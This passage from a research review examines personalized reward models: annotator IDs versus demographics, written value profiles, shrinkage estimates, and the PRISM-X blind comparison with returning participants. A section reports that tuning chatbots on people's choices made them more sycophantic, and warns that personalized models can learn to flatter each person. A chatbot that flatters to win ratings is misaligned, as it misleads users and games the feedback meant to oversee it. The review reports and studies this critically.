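A company may know little about a new user beyond age, gender or a few survey answers. In Deng and colleagues' tests on new annotators, neither description of the annotator improved accuracy, and both lowered it by 3 to 7 points on sentiment.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographics help a model predict individual annotators' labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels by 2,614 American annotators, covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. One version of the model received only the text. The others also received either the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds.

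On new texts by known annotators, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to ID numbers made no substantial difference. On new annotators, demographics barely helped, which would be surprising if the model had learned how, for example, older and younger people differ.

To explain this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared known annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique with those whose combination was common. Demographics helped mainly with the unique ones. The model had used the combination as a substitute for an ID and learned little about demographic groups. This substitution may also have contributed to the gain from group information alone in jury learning, since Gordon and colleagues also tested on known annotators and used more attributes.

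In Deng and colleagues' tests, adding the annotator's ID to the text as plain words lowered BERT's accuracy on the sentiment data from 47% to 39%. When Orlikowski and colleagues used the same method with Llama 3, a larger model, performance on the same data rose well above that of the text-only version. The method did not help in Dong and colleagues' tests on comparisons, perhaps because a model can easily learn from an ID how strict an annotator is, but strictness does not help predict which of two texts the annotator prefers. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test an offset for each annotator, so their results do not show how much of the ID's benefit came from strictness.

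### Written value profiles

An ID doesn't help a model predict the ratings of someone it has never encountered, but newer language models can read a new person's past labels. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads a person's ratings and lists the values behind them, such as "Profanity tolerance" or "Discomfort with stereotyping". A second model, Gemma 2 9B, predicts the person's other ratings from this profile. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

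Three other versions of the same model, fine-tuned on the same ratings, served as comparisons. One received no information about the rater, one received the rater's demographics and survey answers, and one received the rater's past ratings themselves. Each version was run on five random splits of the raters.

One of their datasets, DICES, is unusually useful for studying disagreement about safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgments of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. In one part, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations. In the other, each of 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people from India and the United States.

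Aroyo and colleagues removed 32 annotators for poor work, including people who gave every conversation the same label. Some of these people may have been extremely lenient, so the filter may have narrowed the range of strictness among the remaining annotators.

Sorensen and colleagues used the larger part of DICES, a sample of the toxicity dataset from jury learning, a survey of Americans' opinions, and PRISM. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles in this table.

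| Information about the person | Toxicity | DICES | Opinion survey | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always guessing the most common label | 55.4% | 70.4% | 39.7% | 50.3% |
| None, after training on the text | 70.5% | 71.8% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Demographics and survey answers | 70.7% | 71.6% | 61.0% | 58.6% |
| Written value profile | 74.8% | 75.7% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| Past ratings (up to 32, 16, 32 and 8) | 76.3% | 77.0% | 62.3% | 58.0% |

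Past ratings added 5.8 points on toxicity and 5.2 on DICES. Demographics added almost nothing to either, even though the toxicity survey covered whether people had been targets of toxic comments and how important religion was to them. On the opinion survey, however, political ideology alone raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%. Background information therefore seems to help when it bears directly on the question, as ideology does on political opinions.

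The profiles kept most of the benefit of the past ratings, and a person can read and correct them. To check that predictions followed the profiles' wording, the researchers asked Gemini to match two profiles with two sets of predictions. It matched them correctly about 96% of the time on toxicity and DICES. This shows that the second model uses the profile as a reader would expect, but not that the profile describes the person correctly.

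The quality of the profiles depended on the model that wrote them. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller Gemma models gave 71.5% and 69.9%, no better than using no profile. Models stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro are now available and may write better profiles.

### How much of the gain on DICES is strictness

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups. They drew 100 written profiles at random and searched for the small set that best predicted everyone's ratings when they matched each person to the best-fitting profile in the set. They then assigned each new person to the group whose profile best fitted that person's past ratings.

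On DICES, dividing raters into two groups raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.6%, almost three-quarters of the gain from using past ratings. It also achieved 60% of the reduction in log loss. One group's profile begins with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's with a strong reaction to overt negativity, so much of the gain seems to come from knowing whether someone is lenient or strict. The conversation itself helped little, since the text-only model was 1.4 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

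With four groups, accuracy on DICES reached 76.4%, and the profiles included finer distinctions, such as the importance of context and intent. Raters of different ages, genders, races, education levels and countries were spread almost evenly across the four groups, which fits with the finding that demographics do not predict these ratings.

On the toxicity data, dividing raters into two groups added nothing, and using eight groups added 2.6 points, less than half the gain from past ratings. Raters in that dataset may differ in more ways, or the search may have failed to find the right groups, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier finding about offsets suggests that raters' strictness matters there too, and a written description may convey a threshold poorly.

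*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also groups annotators, by how much they agree with one another. Its grouped models beat both majority voting and models of individual annotators, and they require only one model per group instead of one per person. These groups can still reflect how often annotators flag texts rather than shared opinions about what is offensive. For example, two people who each flag a random 10% of texts will agree on about 82% of all texts. A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would reduce this problem.

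### The same method on chatbot comparisons

PRISM is the only dataset in the table with comparisons between chatbot answers, so its results can be roughly compared with those for labels under the same method. With at most four past judgments per person, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on toxicity, 3.4 on DICES and 1.4 on PRISM. The PRISM gain may be noise, since its 95% interval extends about 2 points on either side.

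Written profiles seem to do better on PRISM, with a gain of 3.8 points, but this is weak evidence that they captured individual tastes. A field that appears to record only the order in which the questionnaire listed its options also reached 60.4%, the same as the profiles. That field should have no predictive value, so it is more likely that the model with no information about the person was poorly trained. Sorensen and colleagues warn that their PRISM results are noisy because they had only about 8,000 comparisons.

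Annotators' strictness can explain part of the difference between PRISM and the other datasets, because it cancels out when an annotator compares two answers, as in PRISM. The choice of answers probably contributes too. Sorensen and colleagues paired each participant's favorite answer with the next best one, so the two were often close in quality, whereas DICES includes both harmless banter and extreme content. Applying the within-annotator comparison test to DICES would remove strictness from its 5-point gain and show whether safety labels still reflect more individual taste than choices between chatbot answers.

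## Deciding how many judgments to collect from each person

In the tests on real raters, more comparisons per person did not bring larger gains. Lee and colleagues' model gained 1.7 points with about nine comparisons per person, while Eldagla and colleagues found no gain among raters with a median of 225 comparisons each. The number of judgments needed from each person depends on how much people differ and how consistently each one chooses.

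### When a person's own average beats everyone's

Suppose a model tries to learn one habit, the share of times a person picks the longer of two answers. It can estimate that share from the person's own choices so far or from the average of the whole population. Let σ² be the noise variance of a single judgment and τ² the variance between people's true shares. After n judgments, the person's own average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The population average has an expected squared error of τ², however many judgments the person gives. The person's own average is therefore the better estimate once

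n > σ² / τ².

For a choice between two options, the noise variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for someone who picks the longer answer half the time. If people's true shares have a standard deviation of 0.10, about two-thirds of people pick the longer answer between 40% and 60% of the time, τ² is 0.01, and the break-even point is 25 judgments. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 quadruples the break-even point to 100 judgments.

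A weighted blend of the two averages does better than either. If w is the weight on the person's own average, the blend's expected squared error is

w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² τ²,

which is smallest when

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

Setting w to 0 gives the population average and setting it to 1 gives the person's own average, so the best blend can't be worse than either on average. Someone who picked the longer answer in eight of ten comparisons has an average of 80%. If the population average is 50% and the break-even point is 25 comparisons, w is 10/(10 + 25), and the blend estimates the person's true share at 59%.

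| Judgments | Weight on the person's own average | Typical error of own average | Typical error of population average | Typical error of blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 22 points | 10 points | 9.1 points |
| 25 | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 80% | 5 points | 10 points | 4.5 points |

A better estimate of a person's share improves predictions only when it falls on the other side of 50% from the previous estimate. The next table shows roughly how often a model that uses only length would predict choices correctly if people's shares follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

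| Judgments per person | Population picks the longer answer 50% of the time | Population picks it 60% of the time, own average only | Population picks it 60% of the time, blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| 25 | 55.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 57.1% | 61.1% | 61.2% |
| Unlimited | 58.0% | 61.7% | 61.7% |

When the population is evenly split, even five judgments help, and the blend makes the same predictions as the person's own average. When the population leans toward longer answers, most people do too, so even unlimited judgments add only 1.7 points. At 25 judgments, a model that uses only the person's own average predicts worse than the pooled model, although both have the same expected error when estimating the person's share.

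To use the formula, researchers need τ², which they can estimate by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance of the raters' averages. If 200 raters each judge 25 pairs and their shares have a standard deviation of 0.14, the observed variance is about 0.02. Chance accounts for 0.25/25 = 0.01 of that, leaving about 0.01 for real differences between raters. If the observed standard deviation were 0.10, chance would account for all of the variance, and the raters might have identical habits.

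### Adjusting for how each rater uses the scale

Statisticians call this kind of blending shrinkage, because it pulls each person's estimate toward the average. *PEBS* applies it to the 0–100 ratings in PRISM. The method leaves a pooled reward model unchanged and fits a line for each rater j:

rating = a_j × (reward model's score) + b_j + noise.

The offset b_j is the rating that rater j gives an answer with a score of zero, and the slope a_j is how much their rating rises when the score rises by one. The method fits a line to each rater's own ratings, then shrinks the slope and the offset separately toward the population's values. The rater's own estimate gets weight τ²/(τ² + V), where V is that estimate's noise variance. For a simple average, V is σ²/n and the weight is the same as before. For a slope, V is σ² divided by n times the variance of the scores the rater saw, so ratings of answers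 with similar scores give little information about the rater's slope.

Across 1,394 PRISM participants, using a single line for everyone to predict held-out ratings gave a root mean squared error of 25.5 points. Separate lines for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and shrunken lines reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the single line's error. Most of the improvement came from learning how generously each person scores, since shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%.

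The unshrunk lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line, while the shrunken ones beat it from five ratings onward. At about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the single line, although under the formula above it should not do so on average. The formula treats the variances as known, and three ratings per person probably give poor estimates of them. *PEBS* recommends using the single line until a person has given five ratings. Shrinkage helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. It is strongest for people who have given few ratings, including those who really are unusual.

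Knowing a person's background hardly improves the starting point. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

With a positive slope, these adjustments cannot change which of two answers the model predicts a rater will choose. The offset, like strictness, cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the slope only multiplies the difference. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and accuracy was 68.34% with and without personal adjustments.

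The slope changes how confident a prediction is. If one answer leads by 1, a slope of 0.5 gives it a 62% chance of winning and a slope of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The adjustments reduced log loss on held-out comparisons by 5.7%, but the median comparison barely changed. *PEBS* attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But if the same rater judged both answers in each comparison, the offset cancels and the improvement must come from the slopes.

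A further experiment used the adjusted scores to relabel preference pairs, and language models retrained on the new labels were 9 to 13 points more accurate on new raters. This gain probably doesn't come from personalization. When the slopes are positive, the new labels for a rater's pairs follow the pooled model's order, so relabeling would mainly replace people's inconsistent choices with the pooled model's predictions.

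The same formula can forecast how much collecting more ratings would help. With σ² and τ² estimated from a short pilot study, n ratings per person should remove a fraction n/(n + σ²/τ²) of the error caused by differences between raters. On PRISM, the forecast reduction in error was 8.4% and the measured reduction was 8.6%. On MultiPref, which records ordered preferences instead of continuous ratings, the forecast was 18% and the measured reduction was 0.5%. The formula assumes that raters' differences and errors follow bell curves, so a forecast that works for ratings may be badly wrong for ordered preferences.

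### More raters or more judgments from each

The break-even formula is about fitting a model to one person. Developers also need judgments to train the part of the model that everyone shares, and for that purpose it is better to have many raters than many judgments from each. This follows from the bound by Barreto and colleagues mentioned earlier. With m raters who each judge n comparisons, the gap between a model's average error in training and across the population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

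(1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18 g m (W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here the error is the usual training penalty, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W is how much the error varies across one rater's comparisons, and B is how much the average error varies across raters. Increasing the number of comparisons per rater, n, shrinks W/n toward zero but doesn't change B. Increasing the number of raters, m, shrinks the whole bound roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

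Suppose that W is 0.09, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and that developers can afford 10,000 comparisons.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.009 |

With 100 raters, unlimited comparisons from each would lower the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is always smallest with one comparison per rater.

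One comparison per rater, though, is too little to learn anyone's weights for a personalized model. Barreto and colleagues get around this by treating the fitting step as part of the model, so every rater must supply some extra comparisons for it. The bound also applies only to a single model chosen in advance. A second version, for the best model in a family, grows with the size of the family, and a family of personalized models is larger than a family of pooled ones. The practical lesson is to collect enough comparisons from each rater to fit the personal part of the model, then spend the rest of the budget on more raters.

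### How fast models learn simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues' model was correct about 70% of the time after ten comparisons from each new simulated rater. They report that it adapted well with 30 comparisons and that additional ones raised accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on new raters also rose with the number of raters in training, which is consistent with the bound.

Dong and colleagues gave their models 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new simulated rater in PersonalLLM. Group preference optimization performed nearly as well as separate models each trained on about 100,000 comparisons.

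Shenfeld and colleagues report that their shared-feature model, PReF, outperformed a pooled model after fewer than ten judgments from a new rater. Its score for ranking answers (the area under the ROC curve) was 10% to 15% higher. All of the judgments came from simulated raters. In one dataset, a language model played 84 raters, each with two fixed tastes, such as a preference for long or short answers. The other dataset is named after PRISM and uses its prompts, but a language model made the choices. The real PRISM choices lack the overlap between raters that PReF needs.

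The paper also compared PReF with two earlier methods on the first dataset. A language model judged how often the personalized answers beat the original model's.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The variational method performed as well as PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten. Its encoder has learned from other raters how to infer a person's preferences from a few choices, which helps most at the start. PReF fits a new set of weights to each person, so it can keep refining them as more answers arrive. Training a separate model for each rater took about 25 times as many answers as PReF to reach the same performance.

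### How fast models learn real raters

Eldagla and colleagues ran the most direct test on real people. They froze the shared part of their model and fitted a personal part to each of the 60 new Community Alignment raters.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Shared part only | With personal part | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
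| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Each choice yields three pairs, so the 50 pairs come from only about 17 choices and the five pairs from about two. But the raters with at least 200 pairs also gained nothing.

The differences from the pooled model shrank toward zero with more data but never became positive. This is the pattern expected from a model that fits only noise, which does worst with the least data and approaches the pooled model as the noise averages out. A model learning a real but weak taste would also start below the pooled model, but would eventually pass it.

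A larger penalty on the personal part would have reduced the losses at five and ten comparisons, where the blend gave too much weight to the new raters' own choices. If τ² is close to zero along the features available to the model, the right weight on those choices is also close to zero.

Results from language models that read a person's history are harder to plot as a curve against the number of judgments. In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, the median Chatbot Arena user had 7 comparisons in all and the median PRISM participant had 22, yet the history helped the 70B Llama model twice as much on Arena as on PRISM. This shows that the number of comparisons isn't what mainly determines the gain, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to conclude that extra comparisons are useless.

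Zhang and colleagues limit the number of past comparisons given to P-GenRM so that it doesn't rely too heavily on the history. Collecting more judgments than the limit enlarges the pool that the comparisons are randomly sampled from, but doesn't increase the number the model receives at once.

When people judge single texts, a larger share of the gain comes from the first few judgments. In Sorensen and colleagues' experiments on real annotators, the first four past labels gave almost two-thirds of the gain from up to 32 labels on toxicity and up to 16 on chatbot safety. With PRISM's comparisons, eight past judgments helped no more than four.

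Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time. This result is for 15 learning choices only, so it doesn't show how performance changes with more or fewer.

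This is encouraging, especially since the model had learned its features from simulated raters, but some of the 67% win rate may come from changes that most people would like. Showing volunteers answers adapted to someone else would have separated this effect from personalization. The 95% interval runs from 57% to 77%, about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 choices were independent. If the extra width reflects differences between the volunteers, their true win rates had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so some probably preferred the default. The test also doesn't show how well the method works with fewer than ten answers from a real person.

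### Two researchers who rated 2,000 ideas each

Most people will never give a chatbot thousands of judgments, but a study that collects that many can show how much a personalized model could gain from them. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas, five for each of 400 requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. They trained a separate reward model for each researcher on 320 of the requests, then measured how often each model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as a researcher's ratings, excluding ties.

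Their control was a model trained on a different person's ratings, which amounts to replacing every parameter at once. They also trained models on ratings from three language models, which received a literature review that the researchers' models did not receive.

| Ratings to predict | Model trained on the same researcher | Model trained on the other researcher | Models trained on language models' ratings |
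|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54% to 67% |
| Researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 46% to 62% |

Each researcher's own model did better than the other researcher's, by 1.9 points for one and 5.3 for the other. Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, but their intervals for two comparisons between language models' ratings, on the same 80 test requests, extend about 3 points on either side. If the uncertainty here is similar, the 5.3-point lead is probably real and the 1.9-point lead could be chance. The leads may also be slightly too large, because Gu and colleagues used those 80 requests to decide which version of each model to keep, which favors a model when it is tested on its own researcher.

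The comparison has no pooled model, so the gain from personalization is unknown. A model trained on both researchers' ratings would have twice as much data, and judging from the table, most of what it learned from one would probably apply to the other. It could beat the model trained on the other researcher, which would make the gain from personalization smaller, or even beat the personalized model as well. For these two people with similar jobs, personalization adds at most a few points, even after 1,600 training ratings from each.

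Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model to propose ideas. The two researchers preferred their own model's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 pairs, respectively. Choosing at random would produce at least 36 wins in 60 pairs about 8% of the time. Only language models compared ideas written for each researcher with ideas written for someone else, so the study doesn't show whether the researchers themselves would prefer the ideas written for them.

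### Why the numbers differ so much

The ratio σ²/τ² explains most of the contrast between these results. Simulated raters often have strong, perfectly consistent preferences. If half always pick the longer answer and half always pick the shorter one, a single comparison is enough to tell which kind a rater is.

Strictness in labeling is almost as easy to learn. In the earlier example, the lenient annotator labels 21% of the texts toxic and the strict one 79%. The variance between them is about 0.08 and the noise variance of a label is about 0.17, so the break-even point is two labels. This fits the large gain from annotators' first four labels. Real people's choices between chatbot answers probably vary less from person to person, and the retest participants changed about a third of their choices within three days. Both factors raise the number of judgments needed.

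A model also needs more judgments if it has more to learn about each person. Each personal weight is estimated with some error, and these errors add up in the score. With 40 answers from each simulated rater, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters differed on 13 traits, and the model did best with at least 32 features, so the right number of features depends on how many ways people differ.

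Collecting more judgments won't help if the model's features don't capture what people disagree about. With only 25 judgments per person, researchers will see a flat line whether the break-even point is 100 judgments or the model lacks a feature it needs. To tell these apart, they need some raters who have each given several times the break-even number of judgments, or a planted preference of about the size they expect to find.

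### Asking more informative questions

Choosing questions carefully can reduce the number of judgments needed from each person. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose each question to reduce the model's uncertainty about a simulated rater's weights, 15 answers worked as well as more than 40 answers to randomly chosen questions.

The saving comes from not asking about what the model already knows. With two features that never vary in the same comparison, the information about one weight is

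β + Σ p(1 − p) z²,

where z is the difference between the two answers on that feature, p is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty about the weight is roughly one divided by the square root of this sum. The penalty has the same effect as the population average in the blend. Using a penalty of β amounts to assuming that people's weights vary around zero with a variance of 1/β.

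Suppose that β is 0.1 and a new rater has judged ten pairs that differ by 1.5 in length and not at all in directness, with p close to 0.5 each time. The information about length is 0.1 + 10 × 0.25 × 2.25 = 5.7, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.42. The information about directness is still 0.1, which leaves an uncertainty of 3.2. An eleventh pair like these would lower the uncertainty about length from 0.42 to 0.40, while a pair that differs by 1 in directness would lower the uncertainty about directness from 3.2 to 1.7.

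The 2.7-fold saving in judgments may not carry over to real people. It depends on the model having the right features, and Shenfeld and colleagues learned theirs from simulated raters. Their method also generates answers at opposite extremes of a feature, but someone who rejects an extremely blunt answer may still prefer ordinary answers to be direct. If a person's choices don't depend on any of the model's features, carefully chosen questions will only give a more precise estimate that those features have zero weight.

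Questions chosen this way are unlike the ones people normally ask, so testing the model requires a separate set of ordinary comparisons, which adds to what each person has to do. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 440 raters with 15 test comparisons each, according to the earlier calculation. Adding 25 comparisons per person for the model to learn from brings the total to about 17,600 comparisons.

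## Checking whether people prefer the personalized model's answers

Developers want personalized reward models for choosing or shaping a chatbot's answers. For that purpose, predicting choices 2 points better than a pooled model is less useful than it sounds, even if a test with enough raters confirms the gain.

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the person sees only the highest-scored one. If a rater's judgments of answers roughly follow a bell curve, the earlier formula linking accuracy to explained variance also gives the correlation between the model's scores and the rater's judgments:

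ρ = sin( π × (accuracy − 1/2) ).

The pooled model's accuracy of 64% corresponds to a correlation of 0.43 between its scores and the rater's judgments, and the personalized model's 66% corresponds to 0.48. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation gives how far the rater's judgment of the chosen answer is above their average, which is 0.75 standard deviations for the pooled model and 0.85 for the personalized one. If each model picks from its own 16 answers, the rater would prefer the personalized model's pick about 53% of the time. Detecting such a preference with 80% power takes about 2,200 independent choices.

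Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the reward model scores the new answers as accurately as it scored those in the test comparisons. The highest-scored answer of 16 is often one that the model has overrated. Training a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers makes this worse, because the chatbot learns to give the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates.

### Asking the same people two years later

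In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, about two years after the original study, to talk with four chatbots without knowing which was which. The untuned chatbot was Meta's Llama 3.1-8B as released. The pooled chatbot was the same model after direct preference optimization on all PRISM participants' choices. The individually tuned chatbot was trained on the same choices, with a soft prompt added for each participant, built from the mix of shared vectors described earlier. The fourth chatbot received a written profile of the participant. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to an 8B or 70B Llama model for this chatbot, and to a profile with only their demographics or one that also included their stated wishes and GPT-4o's summary of their past conversations.

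Each participant completed four rounds, one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial topic, and one on their emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. In each round they typed a prompt, saw the four chatbots' answers side by side in random order, and picked a favorite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and said what they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

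| Chatbot | Share of first choices | Rating compared with untuned | Weekly price compared with untuned | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Untuned | 22.0% | | | 306 characters |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

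Participants clearly preferred both tuned chatbots to the untuned one, including in the wellbeing round. They rated the individually tuned chatbot 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, a much smaller gap. Three-quarters of the individually tuned chatbot's advantage over the untuned one therefore came from learning what participants like in general.

Participants' first choice was one of the two tuned chatbots in about 1,200 of the 1,984 rounds without technical errors, and they chose the individually tuned one in 52.7% of those. In the calculation above, a 2-point gain in accuracy would produce a preference of about this size. The evidence for the preference is weak, with a p-value of 0.045 before correcting for multiple tests and 0.054 after. The difference between the two chatbots was not significant in the rankings participants gave after talking to them, but it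 was significant in the ratings (corrected p = 0.035).

None of the four chatbots used another participant's soft prompt, so some of the 1.46-point gain may not depend on whose soft prompt was used. The gain might have been larger with newer or more data, since the soft prompts came from two-year-old choices, typically from six conversations per person.

People's tastes may also have changed in the meantime. The share of these participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Yet when shown the instructions they had written for an ideal AI in 2023, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. About 47% edited it, mostly in small ways.

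That figure reflects people's general wishes more than which answers they choose. When Chen and colleagues compared PRISM participants' stated priorities with their ratings, nearly everyone wanted factual and helpful answers, with average importance scores of about 89 out of 100. People who gave a quality higher priority tended to favor chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favor answers that scored higher on measurable features meant to capture it. Specific requests were more informative. When participants had asked for shorter answers in written feedback, length counted for less in their ratings, including in later conversations. Someone can therefore still endorse a statement they wrote two years ago and choose different answers than they did then.

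Answer length explains the poor result for written profiles, because that chatbot gave the shortest answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, its disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant. They caution that they used small open models and did not optimize the prompts, so stronger chatbots may make better use of a profile.

Participants also picked the chatbot that felt most personalized to them, and in 79% of rounds they picked their favorite. The chatbot with the written profile came last on this question too, behind the pooled chatbot, which had no information about them. People may therefore call an answer "personalized" largely because they like it.

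When people asked chatbots for relationship advice, they did not rate the more personalized answers as better. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, which they consulted on five consecutive days. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a summary of a long intake survey, and the third received neither. Participants rated the first two chatbots as much more personalized than the third, but no more useful, competent or appropriate. After the first conversation, they were also less inclined to take advice from the first two, though the gap narrowed over the week. These chatbots were personalized through prompts instead of learned preferences, so the study does not test reward models.

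### Longer answers and more flattery

In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a first answer raised the odds that the participant would choose it by a factor of 1.57. The tuned chatbots wrote 49 characters more than the untuned one, which on its own would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.25. The actual factors were 1.31 for the pooled chatbot and 1.46 for the individually tuned one. Length may therefore explain most of the pooled chatbot's advantage and more than half of the individually tuned one's.

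After adjusting for answer length, Kirk and colleagues found that the individually tuned chatbot kept a significant lead over the untuned one on all three main measures, while the pooled chatbot's lead shrank more. They take this as a sign that personal tuning does more than lengthen answers. This is some of the best evidence for a real gain from personal tuning, but it comes from comparing each tuned chatbot with the untuned one, and the direct difference between the two tuned chatbots remains small.

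Tuning also made the chatbots more sycophantic, meaning more flattering and excessively agreeable. A grader built on GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned chatbots scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher on giving specific content.

With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, an extra point of friendliness with one 1.11 points higher, and an extra point of specificity with one 4.88 points higher. If we multiply these figures by how much the tuned chatbots and the others differed on each trait, sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 points of the roughly 7-point gap in their ratings, friendliness for about 0.7 and specificity for about 2.2. These are associations, so the true effects could be larger or smaller.

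This comparison groups the two tuned chatbots together, so it measures the effect of training a chatbot on people's choices, not the effect of personalizing it. A personalized model can also learn how much flattery each person rewards. If it does, its accuracy and the person's ratings will both rise, whether or not the flattery is good for that person. Neither a prediction test nor a blind comparison can detect this problem, because both treat the person's immediate choice as the right answer.

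### Simulated stand-ins for the participants

Many studies of personalization have a language model play the user, and *PRISM-X* tested this practice on the same people. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and stated wishes, then had it rank the four chatbots in two versions of the test. In one, it first read the participant's four transcripts from a round. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the chatbots.

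| Source of the ranking | Names the participant's favorite | Agreement with the full ranking (0 = chance, 1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's transcripts | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The last row compares each participant's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same round. This is a rough measure of consistency, since a repeat test days later would probably show less agreement. Even so, GPT-4o got only about a third of the way from chance to the participants' agreement with themselves. Always picking the individually tuned chatbot would have matched 31.8% of first choices, so GPT-4o's rankings after its own conversations were hardly better than a rule that ignores the individual.

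GPT-4o was much better at predicting the group. Its estimates of the four chatbots' overall popularity had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the participants' choices. However, after reading the transcripts, it ranked the pooled chatbot above the individually tuned one, the reverse of the participants' order. A simulation can therefore detect a gap as large as the one between tuned and untuned chatbots, but it is unreliable for the smaller gap between personalized and pooled ones, which studies of personalization need to measure.

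The order of the transcripts also affected GPT-4o's rankings far more than people's. GPT-4o ranked the first transcript best 34% of the time and the last 15% of the time, or 45% and 7% after its own conversations. Participants ranked the transcript in each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. If a study always shows the personalized answer first, a simulated rater may prefer it for that reason alone.

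The simulated participants were also more alike than real people, and they tended to choose general policy topics such as remote work over sensitive ones such as abortion. They flattered the chatbots much more, scoring 3.4 out of 10 on average against 1.2 for people. In real conversations, flattery by one side tended to bring more flattery from the other, but when simulated users became more flattering, the chatbots became less so. A simulated test would therefore miss this escalation.

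These results limit what we can conclude from the simulated raters in earlier sections. Simulating raters with a formula or a language model given a persona can test whether a method recovers a known preference and how many judgments it needs under ideal conditions, but not whether the person the persona describes would like the resulting answers. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer simulators may do better. But a simulator is better only if it matches people's choices more closely, and researchers often check something else. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), for example, measures success by how closely a simulated user's behavior resembles the real user's in the original conversation.

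Human judges do not solve the problem if they are not the users. In *COPE* (2026), one annotator read descriptions of simulated users and picked the answer that suited each user better. The new method won 120 of 204 pairs, lost 36 and tied 48. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers judged which answer fitted a stated preference, and the new method won 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Both checks test whether an answer matches a description, while the participants in *PRISM-X* judged answers meant for themselves.

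### Better ranking without better text

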